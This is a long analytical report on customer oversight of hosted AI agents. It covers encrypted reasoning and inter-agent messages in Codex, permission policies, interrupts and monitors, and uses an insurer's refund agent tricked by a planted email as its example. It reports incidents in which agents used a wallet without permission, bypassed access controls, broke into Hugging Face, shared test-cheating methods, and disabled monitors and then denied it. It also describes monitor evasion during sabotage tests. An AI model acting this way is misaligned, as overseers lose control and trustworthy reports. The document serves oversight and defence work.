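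People who run real monitors have to make the same choice about sensitivity. In OpenAI's simulation, 13.62% of Astra's tasks were flagged when milder problems such as overstated confidence were counted. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce 1,362 alarms.

The loss also depends on what the insurer can put into a rule. If a policy clearly excludes the phone, the insurer's program can refuse the refund without a monitor. The example concerns the remaining cases, where no simple rule separates good refunds from bad ones.

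### The provider as monitor

The best reply to concerns about lost oversight is that the oversight has moved to the provider. OpenAI has the full record, the most informative of the three, and can run a monitor that few customers could afford. It might also notice the same planted sentence arriving at many companies, while each insurer would see only its own email. On this view, a customer with its own copy of the reasoning would mostly repeat work that OpenAI does better.

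OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor on its API and on customers' work in Codex and ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, when the monitor pauses a conversation in some products, the user can read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to resume. Business customers can also send alerts from all three to their own security team.

The system card's account of this service also doesn't report how many problems the monitor misses in customers' work or how many of its alarms are false. If the insurer ran its own monitor, it could estimate both rates with planted test cases. It could run the same cases through OpenAI's monitor and count the alerts, but it would struggle to learn why the monitor had missed a case.

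OpenAI's internal tests suggest that monitors are likely to miss some cases. When the company ordered Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems, a specialised monitor with the full record caught almost every attempt. The production monitor was less reliable, and Astra sometimes kept it from assigning the top priority level, which immediately alerts the security team.

The two companies may also disagree about what counts as a problem. OpenAI's monitor looks for agents that depart from the user's instructions. A claims manager would also worry if an agent became slightly too generous with doubtful claims, which a monitor built for all of OpenAI's customers may not flag.

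### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, OpenAI can still check a run while processing it. But if the monitor stops a conversation, the insurer may get little explanation and would have to find the cause in its own logs.

The setting also prevents later searches. Providers sometimes discover a new kind of misbehaviour months after it began and look for it in old records. If the insurer's provider kept nothing from June, a better monitor in September can't find June's bad refunds.

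*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain certain information and give it to incident investigators on request. It includes reasoning traces among the sources that can help identify causes. Zero data retention makes this advice harder to follow, but the insurer has a good reason to choose it. Claims can contain medical and financial details that the insurer doesn't want another company to store. An insurer that uses the setting should keep fuller records of its own, because it can't count on the provider's.

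### How soon people learned of OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI's incidents give some idea of how quickly a provider with full access notices a problem and tells others. OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the list had 19 cases, mostly from May and June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI learned of three of the four newest cases, all from June, only in August or September.

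The dates below come from that article and from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

| What OpenAI's agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given them | 26 June | September | The public, in October |
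| Used a German wiki to share ways of cheating on tests | About two months, including June | OpenAI has not said | The public, by 7 September |
| Broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 19 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Switched off security alerts | 3 October | Not reported | The public, on 20 October |
| Removed a monitor and denied it | 6 October | Not reported | The public, on 20 October |

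Of these five cases, the first three happened during tests or evaluations and the last two in internal coding jobs, so none arose in a customer's deployment. OpenAI also says the Hugging Face attack did not affect its customers' data. The dates therefore can't show how soon OpenAI would warn an insurer about a bad refund. They do show that OpenAI could take months to notice misconduct in its own tests, where it had the raw reasoning and no customer's retention setting applied.

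In the wallet case, the reasoning showed that the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and went ahead. In another June case, an agent repeatedly asked itself whether it was ethical to bypass a government website's access controls, then did so and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader did not consistently flag this as a problem. The trace contained the evidence, but that helps only if a person or program looks for the right thing.

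OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, so it may now notice such cases sooner. The two October cases became public within about two weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that one of those agents weakened the monitoring and then denied it. A customer who trusted that denial would have thought the monitor was still running, but a record of the agent's code changes could have shown otherwise.

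A provider may notice a problem and not announce it. OpenAI publicly confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Nolan notes that no American law required disclosure, while OpenAI had sent a report to the European Commission.

Evidence from customers' own use is thin. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without consent. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it deserves some caution. Deleted files are also usually easier to notice than a refund that looks normal in the accounts.

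Wider lists have the same weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. It relies mostly on public reporting and can't rule out that companies missed or never disclosed much more severe incidents.

Outside experts can read raw reasoning when a provider lets them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks. It limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a version of Astra before release and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

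## OpenAI Codex: encrypted instructions between agents

Until June 2026, most of the text that providers hid from customers was the model's own reasoning. That month, OpenAI also began encrypting the instructions that agents in Codex, its programming tool, give each other.

Codex can split a large job between several agents. A main agent reads the developer's request, starts subagents that work in parallel, each on its own written task, and combines their results. Suppose a developer at the insurer asks Codex to tidy the refund program and remove the rules for phone policies that the company no longer sells. The main agent might have one subagent delete old rule files, another update the tests and a third correct the documentation. The developer wrote only the original request, and the main agent wrote the three tasks. If a task is badly written, a subagent can do damage by following it exactly.

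### The record before and after

Codex saves a history of each session on the developer's machine. Before the change, this history included every task as ordinary text. A simplified entry, with an invented task, would have looked like this:

```json
{ "content": "Delete the rule files for phone policies we no longer sell." }
```

The same entry now has an empty content field and a string that the developer can't read:

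```json
{ "content": "",
  "encrypted_content": "gAAAAABq3x..." }
```

*Codex Is Still Open Source*, an essay on the change, explains that the text travels from OpenAI's servers to the local program and back, as an encrypted reasoning block does, except that the servers decrypt it for the subagent's model. Anyone can read or modify the local program's source code, but this doesn't let them decrypt the text, because the program never has the key.

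The encryption applies when an agent starts a subagent, messages one that is already running, or gives one a follow-up task. Codex already encrypted the model's reasoning and the compressed version of earlier conversation that OpenAI's servers produce when a session gets too long. The essay argues that a task is different because it directs another agent to act. This distinction is fair, since an auditor wouldn't expect to read an employee's private thoughts but would expect to read an email in which that employee told a colleague to delete some files.

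### How the change spread

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June | OpenAI merges the encryption into Codex's public code |
| 8 June | Version 0.138.0 brings it to users |
| 13 June | Ignat Remizov reports the loss of the readable record in GitHub issue 28058 |
| 4 July | Issue 31097 reports that GPT-5.5 ignores the setting that should turn the new system off |
| 14 July | Version 0.144.4 makes the new system mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra |

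Remizov is chief technology officer of Zolvat, a payment service. *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026), his report on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code, confirms the date of the merge. The release date comes from Vaughan (2026), who writes guides to Codex. His guide to the new version, *Codex CLI v0.138*, appeared on 9 June, which is consistent with that release date.

At first, the encryption affected only people who used MultiAgentV2, the newer of Codex's two systems for running subagents. The older system kept tasks readable, so developers could in principle avoid the problem by turning the new one off. This didn't work with GPT-5.5 for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported in mid-July that OpenAI had apparently moved GPT-5.5 back to the readable system. Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* still lists GPT-5.5 as affected,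 but its source is the 4 July issue, so The Decoder's account is probably more current.

By then the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, required the new system, while Luna, the smallest, stayed on the old one. OpenAI also removed task text from the list of running agents on 14 July. No documented setting would restore the text, so developers who wanted Sol to manage its own subagents in Codex faced a technical limit. Several developers also reported that handoffs failed under the new system because the subagent's task could not be decrypted, sometimes even when both agents used the same model.

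### A wrong task or a misread one

Suppose the first subagent deletes `phone_exclusions.json`, a file the refund program still needs to reject claims for phones without cover. The main agent may have given it a wrong task, such as deleting every rule file unchanged since 2024. Or the task may have been right, and the subagent may have mistaken this file for one from an old policy. Before June, the developer could have found out which by reading one line of the history.

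| What the developer wants to know | What the local history contains |
|---|---|
| When the subagent started | The call that started it |
| What it did | Its tool calls, commands, their output and the changes to files |
| What it reported at the end | Its final result, as readable text |
| What task it received | Encrypted text |
| Why the main agent chose that task | Encrypted reasoning |

The developer can still find the command that deleted the file and probably restore the file. The history also contains clues about the task. If the subagent sorted the files by date before deleting any, the task may have mentioned dates, and the final report might describe "removing rule files unchanged since 2024". But a subagent that had misread its task would report the misread version, so the developer can't tell from that sentence whether the main agent asked for the deletion or the subagent misunderstood.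 Running the job again doesn't answer the question either, because the main agent may word the task differently, and the developer can't read the new version.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the task was wrong, the developer should make the original request more precise or tell the main agent not to delegate deletions. If the subagent misread a good task, a stronger model might help more. Pareekh Jain, an analyst quoted by Vaughan, adds poor orchestration as another possible cause, which developers can no longer tell apart from the other two. For example, two subagents might be given jobs that overlap, even though each job is sensible on its own.

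Because of the encryption, a monitoring program can also no longer read a task and raise an alarm before the subagent acts. Vaughan suggests saving the task text with a hook, a small script that runs before each tool call, but warns that the hook may receive only the encrypted version. That seems almost certain, because the servers encrypt the text before anything on the developer's machine can read it.

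The company can still control which commands run. OpenAI's description of how it runs Codex for its own staff gives examples of rules that let certain read-only commands run without approval, and of requirements that administrators set and users can't override. If the insurer had required a person to approve every deletion, that person could have saved the file without knowing what the task said, as long as they recognised the file's name.

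### Possible reasons for the encryption

OpenAI had given no reason for merging the change by the time The Decoder reported on it. Other people's explanations are therefore guesses, some more convincing than others.

The most common guess is that OpenAI encrypts the instructions to prevent distillation. A good task description shows how a strong model breaks up a problem and selects what to tell a helper, which would be useful for training a weaker model to do the same. The Decoder notes that people suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This explanation fits OpenAI's treatment of reasoning, and it would account for OpenAI hiding the text from the customer as well as from outsiders. However, the subagents' commands and results remain readable, and they are also useful to someone trying to copy the model.

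The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible an explanation, since encryption would spare OpenAI from storing the tasks in readable form, as encryption already does with its models' reasoning. That is a good reason to pass an encrypted copy through the customer's machine, but it doesn't explain why the customer shouldn't have a readable copy too, particularly when the code, commands and results are already on the same disk in plain text.

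In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, Vaughan thinks OpenAI probably wanted to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions. Encrypting the stored text would do little to prevent that, because the subagent receives the decrypted task and could repeat it.

A more ordinary security reason for the encryption is to make sure that nobody alters a task on its way to the subagent. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* similarly advises companies to encrypt and sign messages between agents, with separate keys for separate zones of trust. So encryption between agents isn't suspicious in itself, but oversight depends on who holds the key, and in Codex only OpenAI does. A signature on readable text would have been enough to detect tampering.

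### Remizov's proposal

Remizov doesn't ask OpenAI to drop the encryption. He proposes that the subagent continue to receive the encrypted task while Codex saves a readable copy for the developer. He has also built a working version of Codex that does this. According to Vaughan, it offers three modes:

- **Encrypted:** Codex stores only the encrypted text, as it does now.
- **Encrypted with audit:** the subagent receives the encrypted text, and Codex also stores a readable copy.
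- **Plaintext:** Codex neither sends nor stores the task in encrypted form.

The readable copy can be up to 8 KiB, or roughly 1,300 English words, which should be enough for most tasks. Codex saves it in the session history and shows it in the terminal, so the insurer's developer could again read what the first subagent had to delete.

Where the copy comes from affects how far an auditor can trust it. The local program can't decrypt the task, and Remizov's version adds a field for readable text to the definitions of the delegation tools. The main agent therefore appears to write the task twice, once for the subagent and once for the record. The two texts will usually match, but a model could shorten the copy for the record or leave something out, and the developer couldn't check. OpenAI could avoid this by having its servers copy the text just before encrypting it.

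Vaughan presents the proposal as resolving the conflict between security and transparency, and it does if OpenAI's aim is to protect messages from tampering or to avoid storing readable text on its own servers. If the aim is to prevent distillation, the proposal would remove nearly all of the encryption's protection, because anyone with a Codex account could collect the readable copies. OpenAI could limit the readable copies to business customers under contract, or decrypt individual tasks on request after an incident. Either would be a smaller concession than releasing raw reasoning, since a task is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it. Either would also be enough to answer the question about the deleted file, though neither would help developers on ordinary subscriptions.

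In the meantime, a company can run Remizov's version, but it has to keep up with OpenAI's frequent releases. It can also use Luna if a weaker model is good enough. Vaughan suggests telling the main agent to write each task to a log file before delegating it. This is easy to set up, but it depends on the model following the instruction and logging the same words it sends.

The most reliable workaround is to avoid Codex's built-in subagents. The insurer can write a program that starts separate Codex sessions and gives each one its task as an ordinary prompt. The tasks are then files on the insurer's machines, and a person or another program can check them before any session starts. This takes more engineering, and the insurer loses some of the benefit of letting the model choose when to start subagents.

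### The position in November 2026

OpenAI had not replied to Remizov's issue by 27 July, according to Vaughan, and no public reply or fix has come to light since. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists version 0.169.0 on 13 November, so OpenAI could have changed what the local program saves in any of many releases. But its current developer documentation suggests that its general approach is the same.

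That documentation, OpenAI's guide to a beta feature called Multi-agent, still described messages between agents as encrypted in late November. The feature brings subagents to the Responses API, so a developer can use them in any program. If the insurer rebuilt its refund agent this way, the main agent might read the email with the planted instruction and start a subagent to handle the payment. In simplified form, the insurer's program would receive this:

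```json
{ "type": "multi_agent_call",
  "action": "spawn_agent",
  "agent": "/root",
  "task_name": "payments",
  "fork_turns": "all",
  "message": "enc_..." }
```

The insurer can read which agent acted, what kind of action it took and the name it gave the subagent. The "fork_turns" field shows how much of the earlier conversation the subagent received. In this case the subagent received the whole conversation, so an investigator would know that it read the planted email. Later messages include the names of their sender and recipient, and an identifier links each action to its result. The insurer could work out every instance of one agent contacting another, and when it happened, but could not read the messages.

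The encryption applies in both directions, so a subagent's message to the main agent is also unreadable. The subagents' ordinary output still seems to be available, since OpenAI's sample code prints it as it arrives. Reasoning summaries and the setting that caps the number of tool calls are unavailable in this mode. Using Luna does not avoid the encryption, because the guide covers all GPT-5.6 models and makes no exception for Luna.

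The insurer can still block the payment, because its own program runs the refund tool whichever agent calls it. Every subagent can use all the tools in the request, but each call includes the name of the agent that made it, so the program could accept refund calls from one agent and reject them from the rest.

Business customers may be able to find the missing text in OpenAI's compliance export, which includes Codex prompts and tool calls, but Vaughan notes that the company hasn't disclosed whether it keeps readable copies of delegated tasks. A customer could find out by running a harmless job with subagents and searching the export for the tasks. Vaughan also argues that the encryption conflicts with the EU's AI Act, but his posts give the wrong date for the relevant duties, which a later section covers.

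In Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, the main agent starts a subagent through an ordinary tool call that contains the task as readable text, and the call is saved in the session files on the developer's machine. For Enterprise customers with recording turned on, the task should also appear in the Compliance API's transcripts, which include tool calls. If a Claude subagent deleted `phone_exclusions.json`, the developer could compare its task with what it did, but still could not see Claude's reasoning. Anthropic is as worried about distillation as OpenAI and hides reasoning just as strictly, so its choice is some evidence that a provider can protect reasoning without hiding the instructions its agents give each other.

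## Hosted agents: Claude Managed Agents and the OpenAI Agents API

Codex runs its harness on the developer's own machine, so a developer who can't read a subagent's task can still see the subagent's commands and require approval for them. With a hosted agent, the provider runs the harness as well. The insurer sends the provider a task and receives events that report the agent's completed and proposed actions. It sees only the steps that appear in those events. It can block a step only if the harness waits for the insurer's answer or the step passes through one of the insurer's own systems.

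### Events in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, dates from April 2026 and is still in beta. Each job runs in a session, which can continue over many exchanges. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes the events that pass in each direction. These matter most for oversight:

| Event | Sender | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `user.message` | Customer | Gives the agent a task or a new instruction |
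| `user.tool_confirmation` | Customer | Allows or denies a waiting tool call |
| `user.custom_tool_result` | Customer | Returns the result of a tool that the customer runs |
| `user.interrupt` | Customer | Tells the agent to stop |
| `agent.message` | Anthropic | Delivers Claude's text once the model has finished it |
| `agent.tool_use`, `agent.mcp_tool_use` | Anthropic | Reports a call to a built-in tool or a connected service |
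| `agent.custom_tool_use` | Anthropic | Asks the customer to run one of its own tools |
| `session.status_idle` | Anthropic | Reports that the agent has stopped, and why |

The "mcp" in one of these names stands for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The insurer could use it to connect its mailbox, policy database and refund system.

The live stream carries only events that occur after the customer opens it, but Anthropic keeps the session's history until the customer deletes it. A monitoring program that loses its connection can therefore fetch what it missed. The insurer should still copy the events elsewhere, because anyone at the insurer who can delete a session can also delete the evidence it contains.

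### Permission policies

Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three policies for tools that run on Anthropic's side. Under "always_allow", the tool runs without confirmation. Under "always_ask", the session pauses until the customer allows or denies the call. Under "auto", Anthropic's server decides whether to run each call, deny it or pass it to the customer. An earlier Korean version, *권한 정책*, lists only the first two, so "auto" was added later.

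The default depends on the kind of tool. Built-in tools, including a command line, start on "always_allow". Tools from MCP servers start on "always_ask", so that a tool newly added to a server can't run without approval. No tool uses "auto" unless the customer chooses it. If an insurer connected its refund system through MCP and kept these defaults, it would have to approve every refund, but Claude could delete files from the command line without approval. If the sandbox also held a password for the refund system, Claude might be able to issue refunds from the command line without approval too.

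Customers can set a policy for each tool, but a running session keeps the settings it started with. If the insurer discovered the false refund at noon and switched the refund tool to "always_ask", sessions started that morning could keep paying refunds without approval. The insurer would have to stop those sessions separately.

With "auto", Anthropic considers the tool, the call's input, the agent's earlier calls and what the customer has asked for. It takes the customer's requests only from `user.message` events, never from tool results, web pages or messages between agents. The line planted in the claimant's email therefore doesn't count as the insurer's request if Claude reads the email through the mailbox tool. But it does count if the insurer's program pastes the email into a `user.message`, and the server could then allow a refund that it would otherwise have denied. Anthropic warns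 customers about this and recommends "always_ask" for tools that an untrusted user should not be able to trigger.

The customer can't override a denial under "auto". This protects an insurer whose own program would approve anything, but it also lets Anthropic block a legitimate refund. Anthropic's description gives no error rates for these judgements.

Each event for a built-in or MCP tool records whether the call was allowed, denied or held, and usually which policy applied. An auditor can therefore tell whether a payment ran under a standing permission or waited for approval. The auditor can learn little about why the server decided as it did under "auto", because the reason recorded for a denial is just a short code, "high_risk".

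### The refund with and without a pause

Suppose the insurer lets Claude read emails and look up insurance policies freely. These two runs differ only in the policy on the refund tool.

| Step | Refund tool on "always_allow" | Refund tool on "always_ask" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `user.message`: process the new claims | The same |
| 2 | `agent.mcp_tool_use`: read the email. The result contains the planted line | The same |
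| 3 | `agent.mcp_tool_use`: look up the policy. The result shows no cover | The same |
| 4 | `agent.mcp_tool_use`: pay €400, marked "allow" | `agent.mcp_tool_use`: pay €400, marked "ask" |
| 5 | The refund system pays and returns a result | `session.status_idle`: the session waits for an answer |
| 6 | `agent.message`: the claim is settled | `user.tool_confirmation`: deny |
| 7 | `session.status_idle`: the turn has ended | Claude receives the refusal and continues |
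| Last moment to stop the payment in the session | An interrupt that takes effect before step 4 | Any time before someone sends "allow" |

In the first run, the payment is probably under way by the time anyone can read the event that reports it. To stop it, a person would have to notice the planted line or the missing cover in the earlier results, then interrupt Claude in the few seconds before it requests the payment. The insurer would have a good record of the loss but, in practice, couldn't prevent it unless the refund system had its own check.

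In the second run, the insurer's program receives an event like this, shortened here:

```json
{ "type": "agent.mcp_tool_use",
  "id": "sevt_01...",
  "name": "pay_refund",
  "input": { "amount_eur": 400 },
  "evaluated_permission": "ask" }
```

The program can then refuse and give a reason, which Claude receives as the result of its call:

```json
{ "type": "user.tool_confirmation",
  "tool_use_id": "sevt_01...",
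  "result": "deny",
  "deny_message": "This policy does not cover the phone." }
```

The session waits indefinitely for this answer, so the payment can stay on hold over a weekend. Unlike with the inference hooks in Anthropic's subscription apps, the insurer answers each call separately, so it can refuse the false refund and allow a genuine one.

A program can also give the answer. The insurer's code could deny refunds without cover, allow small routine ones and send the rest to a claims handler. Staff would then not have to click through several hundred "always_ask" requests a day. But the answer can only be "allow" or "deny". If the insurer wants to lower the amount, it has to make the refund tool a custom tool, which runs in the insurer's own program and to which the permission policies don't apply.

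"Always ask" makes the harness wait for confirmation, but it doesn't guarantee that a person looks at the payment. Anthropic's sample code for confirmations approves every pending call. If a developer copied it unchanged into the refund agent, the log would show confirmations for payments that no person had reviewed. A handler who sees only "Pay €400?" would also struggle to judge the payment, because the evidence against the refund is in the email and the policy. The insurer's own screen has to show both next to the question.

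### What an interrupt does

An interrupt stops further work but can't reverse a payment that has already been made. When the customer sends `user.interrupt`, Anthropic confirms only that it has queued the event. Claude stops immediately if it is writing, but the interrupt may take longer to apply if a tool call is running. The event then appears in the stream with the time Anthropic processed it, and the session normally becomes idle.

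Anthropic gives an interrupted turn the same stop reason, "end_turn", as one that finished normally. An auditor cannot tell from the final status alone whether somebody intervened, and would need to look for an interrupt event before it.

According to Anthropic, an interrupt in a session with several agents applies to all of them unless the customer names one. But it does not end open workflow runs, which work in separate threads and can keep the session active. An insurer with an emergency button should therefore test it on a session with open workflow runs.

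The customer can also set a budget, and Anthropic pauses the work when the session's cost reaches it. The budget covers only what the customer spends on Claude, so Claude could pay out thousands of euros in refunds without any of that money counting towards it.

### Reasoning in the session viewer

Developers can read a session in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for API customers. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the viewer shows the conversation, including thinking and tool calls with their inputs and results, and every raw event on the current thread. Anthropic does not specify there whether the thinking is a summary, but it says elsewhere that it will not give developers the raw reasoning, so they should expect a summary at most.

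Only people with the Developer or Admin role can open the viewer. A claims manager who wants to know why Claude paid a claim would need one of these roles or help from a colleague who has one. The developer can download the transcript as JSON, a structured text format, or use OpenTelemetry to send records of turns, model requests and tool uses to the insurer's monitoring system.

### Events and approvals in the OpenAI Agents API

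OpenAI's hosted service entered public beta on 10 September 2026. It reports live progress as events and saves completed messages and tool calls as "items". The stream does not replay missed events, and OpenAI says saved items can restore completed work but not every intermediate event. A monitor that was offline during the refund could still find the email and the payment if the agent reached both through tools whose results OpenAI saved.

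In the saved record, reasoning items contain summaries and have no field for the raw text, according to the API reference, OpenAI's *Agents*. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* warns that the API doesn't report whether a command's output was cut short. A "completed" turn also doesn't mean that every tool worked, so the insurer can't treat that status as proof that a refund went through. For a broader view, customers can inspect traces of model responses, tool calls and subagent activity, or export them in an OpenTelemetry format.

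OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe an equivalent of Anthropic's "always_ask" for individual MCP calls. An OpenAI session pauses when it needs the result of a function tool, a connection to the customer's machine, or permission to visit or sign in to a website. OpenAI's *MCP connections* says the service calls MCP tools itself, so the customer's application "does not need to handle each call." The customer can restrict which tools the agent may use, but a permitted refund tool would behave much as it does under "always_allow".

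This is less protection than OpenAI offers in its Responses API. MCP calls there pause for approval by default, according to the company's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool*. An insurer that moved its agent to the hosted service and kept the same MCP connection could lose an approval step it had relied on.

The insurer can restore the pause by making the refund tool a function that runs in its own code. As OpenAI's *Functions* describes, the session then waits for the result, so the insurer can hold the payment for a person to review or change the amount. The insurer also has to record each payment carefully. If the connection fails after the money has moved but before the result reaches OpenAI, a program that reruns the function without checking that record could pay twice.

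OpenAI seems to regard payment approval as the customer's job. In its sample application for reviewing invoices and contracts, the agent recommends a decision, and the customer's application and a person are responsible for approval.

On 30 October, OpenAI added automatic review for eligible uses of the Agents API. The feature comes from Codex, where a separate reviewer agent receives a compact transcript and the exact request, then decides whether the action may cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI designed the reviewer to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security and causing irreversible damage. A €400 refund through an approved tool doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the insurer shouldn't rely on the reviewer to block it.

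### Cancelling a turn

A customer can redirect an OpenAI agent by sending a message while it works, or cancel the current turn. Cancelling keeps the session and its earlier work, and the turn appears as cancelled in the stream, so the intervention is easier to find later than it is in Anthropic's record. OpenAI does not explain what happens to a tool call that has already started, so the insurer can't rely on cancelling to stop a payment in progress.

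OpenAI notes that closing the event stream doesn't stop the agent. A handler who closed the stream after seeing something suspicious would no longer see what the agent was doing while it kept working.

Since 30 October, customers have also been able to change the tools in a running session. A change to function tools or MCP servers takes effect at the next model call. If the insurer found the planted email, it could remove the refund tool from every open session and let the agents finish their other work.

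### Compaction of earlier context

When a long session nears the limit of the model's context, the text the model can take in at once, the harness replaces earlier material with a shorter version. OpenAI calls this compaction and presents it as a convenience, because developers can run an agent for hours without writing their own compaction code. The process has been automatic since launch. It now runs in the background by default, although a customer can make the agent wait until compaction has finished.

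Compaction makes it harder to know what information the agent was using. In the Responses API, customers' programs can pass the compacted material from one request to the next, but OpenAI encrypts it and says it is not meant for people to interpret. In the Agents API, OpenAI manages compaction itself. The September API reference lists 12 kinds of output item, and none of them records what a compaction kept.

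Suppose one session handles claims all day. The agent reads the planted email at ten o'clock, and the harness compacts the conversation at noon. The compacted version might keep the statement that a manager has approved a refund but lose the fact that the statement came from a claimant. If the agent made a false payment that afternoon, an investigator could find the original email among the saved items but couldn't confirm that it had influenced the payment. Starting a new session for each claim would avoid most of this problem.

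### Subagents on OpenAI's servers

The OpenAI harness can also create subagents, send them messages, wait for them and interrupt them. The harness carries out these actions itself and notifies the insurer's program. The insurer can't refuse a particular delegation, but it can leave delegation off when it creates the session or limit how many subagents run at once (the default is six).

Subagents inherit the main agent's MCP tools and credentials, but OpenAI does not let them use function tools. If the insurer connects its refund system through MCP, any subagent can issue refunds. Making the refund tool a function instead means that only the main agent can request a refund, and the insurer's code can check the request.

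An investigator can trace a command to the subagent that ran it, but may not be able to read the instruction that led to it, because delegation records can omit the instruction and OpenAI sometimes encrypts it, as it does in Codex. Claude Managed Agents handles approvals across agents more simply. When a subagent's tool call needs an answer, Anthropic copies the event to the main thread, where the insurer's program is already listening.

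### Hosted and self-hosted sandboxes

Both companies let customers run the agent's commands and store its files on their own machines, while the provider runs the harness. Anthropic's *Environments* lists a cloud environment, with unrestricted or limited network access, and a self-hosted one. OpenAI documents the choice of where to run the agent's commands in more detail.

| | OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Self-hosted sandbox |
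|---|---|---|
| Who runs the harness | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Where commands run | On OpenAI's machines | On machines the customer controls |
| Network access | Open by default; the customer can block it or allow up to 100 named hosts | The customer's firewall, which must let through two OpenAI addresses |
| Record of commands and files | What OpenAI reports | The same, plus the customer's own monitoring |
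| Emergency stop | Cancel the turn | The same, or cut the connection or switch off the machine |

According to OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a small program called the executor runs on the customer's machine and carries out the harness's requests. The customer's application still doesn't approve each command, but a customer such as an insurer can install a file monitor that records every change, or give the agent an account that can read insurance policies but not change them. These controls work even if OpenAI's event stream leaves something out or the harness behaves unexpectedly.

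The insurer also has to limit the passwords it places in the sandbox, because code written by the agent can read them. The key that connects the executor to OpenAI poses little risk because it can't be used for anything else. For its hosted sandbox, OpenAI offers a vault that keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox, which may be safer than what a small company would set up itself.

Even when the sandbox is on the insurer's machine, OpenAI connects to an MCP server from its own service by default. The request to pay €400 would then go from OpenAI to the refund system without crossing the sandbox's firewall. The insurer can change the "connection_origin" setting so that the connection starts from its own environment. It could then send the traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that checks each payment. If the insurer runs the MCP server, it could also put the check there, which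 would work with either kind of sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, a session can outlive its environment. If an organisation hosts the environment on its own machine, switching that machine off stops local commands but may not stop calls that OpenAI makes directly.

The data rules differ too. Anthropic excludes Managed Agents from zero data retention, except for the self-hosted version. OpenAI makes no such exception for its Agents API, and it offers data residency only in the United States. A European insurer that needs its claims data to stay in Europe might therefore have to rule out OpenAI's service.

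### What the open-source harness can explain

The Agents API runs on the Codex harness, whose public code includes the exact policy that Codex's automatic reviewer follows. Before deployment, the insurer's developers could, for example, run the public version with a test email to find out which actions would trigger a review.

The code is less useful for explaining last Tuesday's refund. OpenAI runs the hosted copy and keeps changing it, so an investigator would first need to know which version was running. The insurer can't inspect that copy and has to trust that it matches the public one. Even with the right version, the investigator could learn only why the harness allowed the payment without a pause, not why the model requested it.

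### The case for hosting

A small insurer with two developers may get better oversight from a hosted agent than from one it builds itself. If a refund has to wait over a weekend for approval, the insurer's own software must save the run, notify someone, accept an answer on Monday and continue from the same point. It must also keep a complete record and recover from lost connections without issuing the refund twice. Anthropic's hosted service provides the pausing and record-keeping, and asks for approval of MCP tools by default.

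OpenAI likewise says that applications built on the Responses API or its development kit do not inherit Codex's automatic review, so their developers have to add one. It advises them to enforce separate limits on files, networks and identities, to record decisions and outcomes, and to block an action if its review fails or takes too long. This is sound advice, but a small team may never implement all of it.

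Hosting can also make a complicated agent easier to follow. Jack Weissenberger, chief technology officer of Ciridae, says in OpenAI's launch announcement that subagents were "pretty cumbersome to observe and orchestrate" in his company's old setup. OpenAI chose the testimonial, so it isn't independent evidence, but the problem he describes is common. With a standard set of events, an auditor can also learn one format and use it for every agent the company runs on that service.

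A team that could have built good controls itself loses more, because it has to work with the pauses and records that the provider offers. The provider can also change these during a beta. OpenAI changed how compaction works by default 50 days after launch.

The insurer can also keep control of the refund tool by running it in its own code, while either provider runs the session and stores the record.

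## Checking from outside which model is running and how much it reasons

Before deploying its refund agent, the insurer tests one model at one level of reasoning effort. A month later, its program still sends the same model name and effort setting, but the insurer has only the provider's word that the same model is running at the same effort. The insurer also can't check the number of hidden reasoning tokens on the bill.

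Buying through a reseller adds another company to trust. A relay, which forwards requests to several developers' models through one connection, can send a request to a cheaper model or change the settings, and the customer still receives a normal-looking answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) failed a check of the model's identity. The live tests described below all examined companies that host or resell other developers' models, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic treats direct customers.

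### Comparing answers with a reference sample

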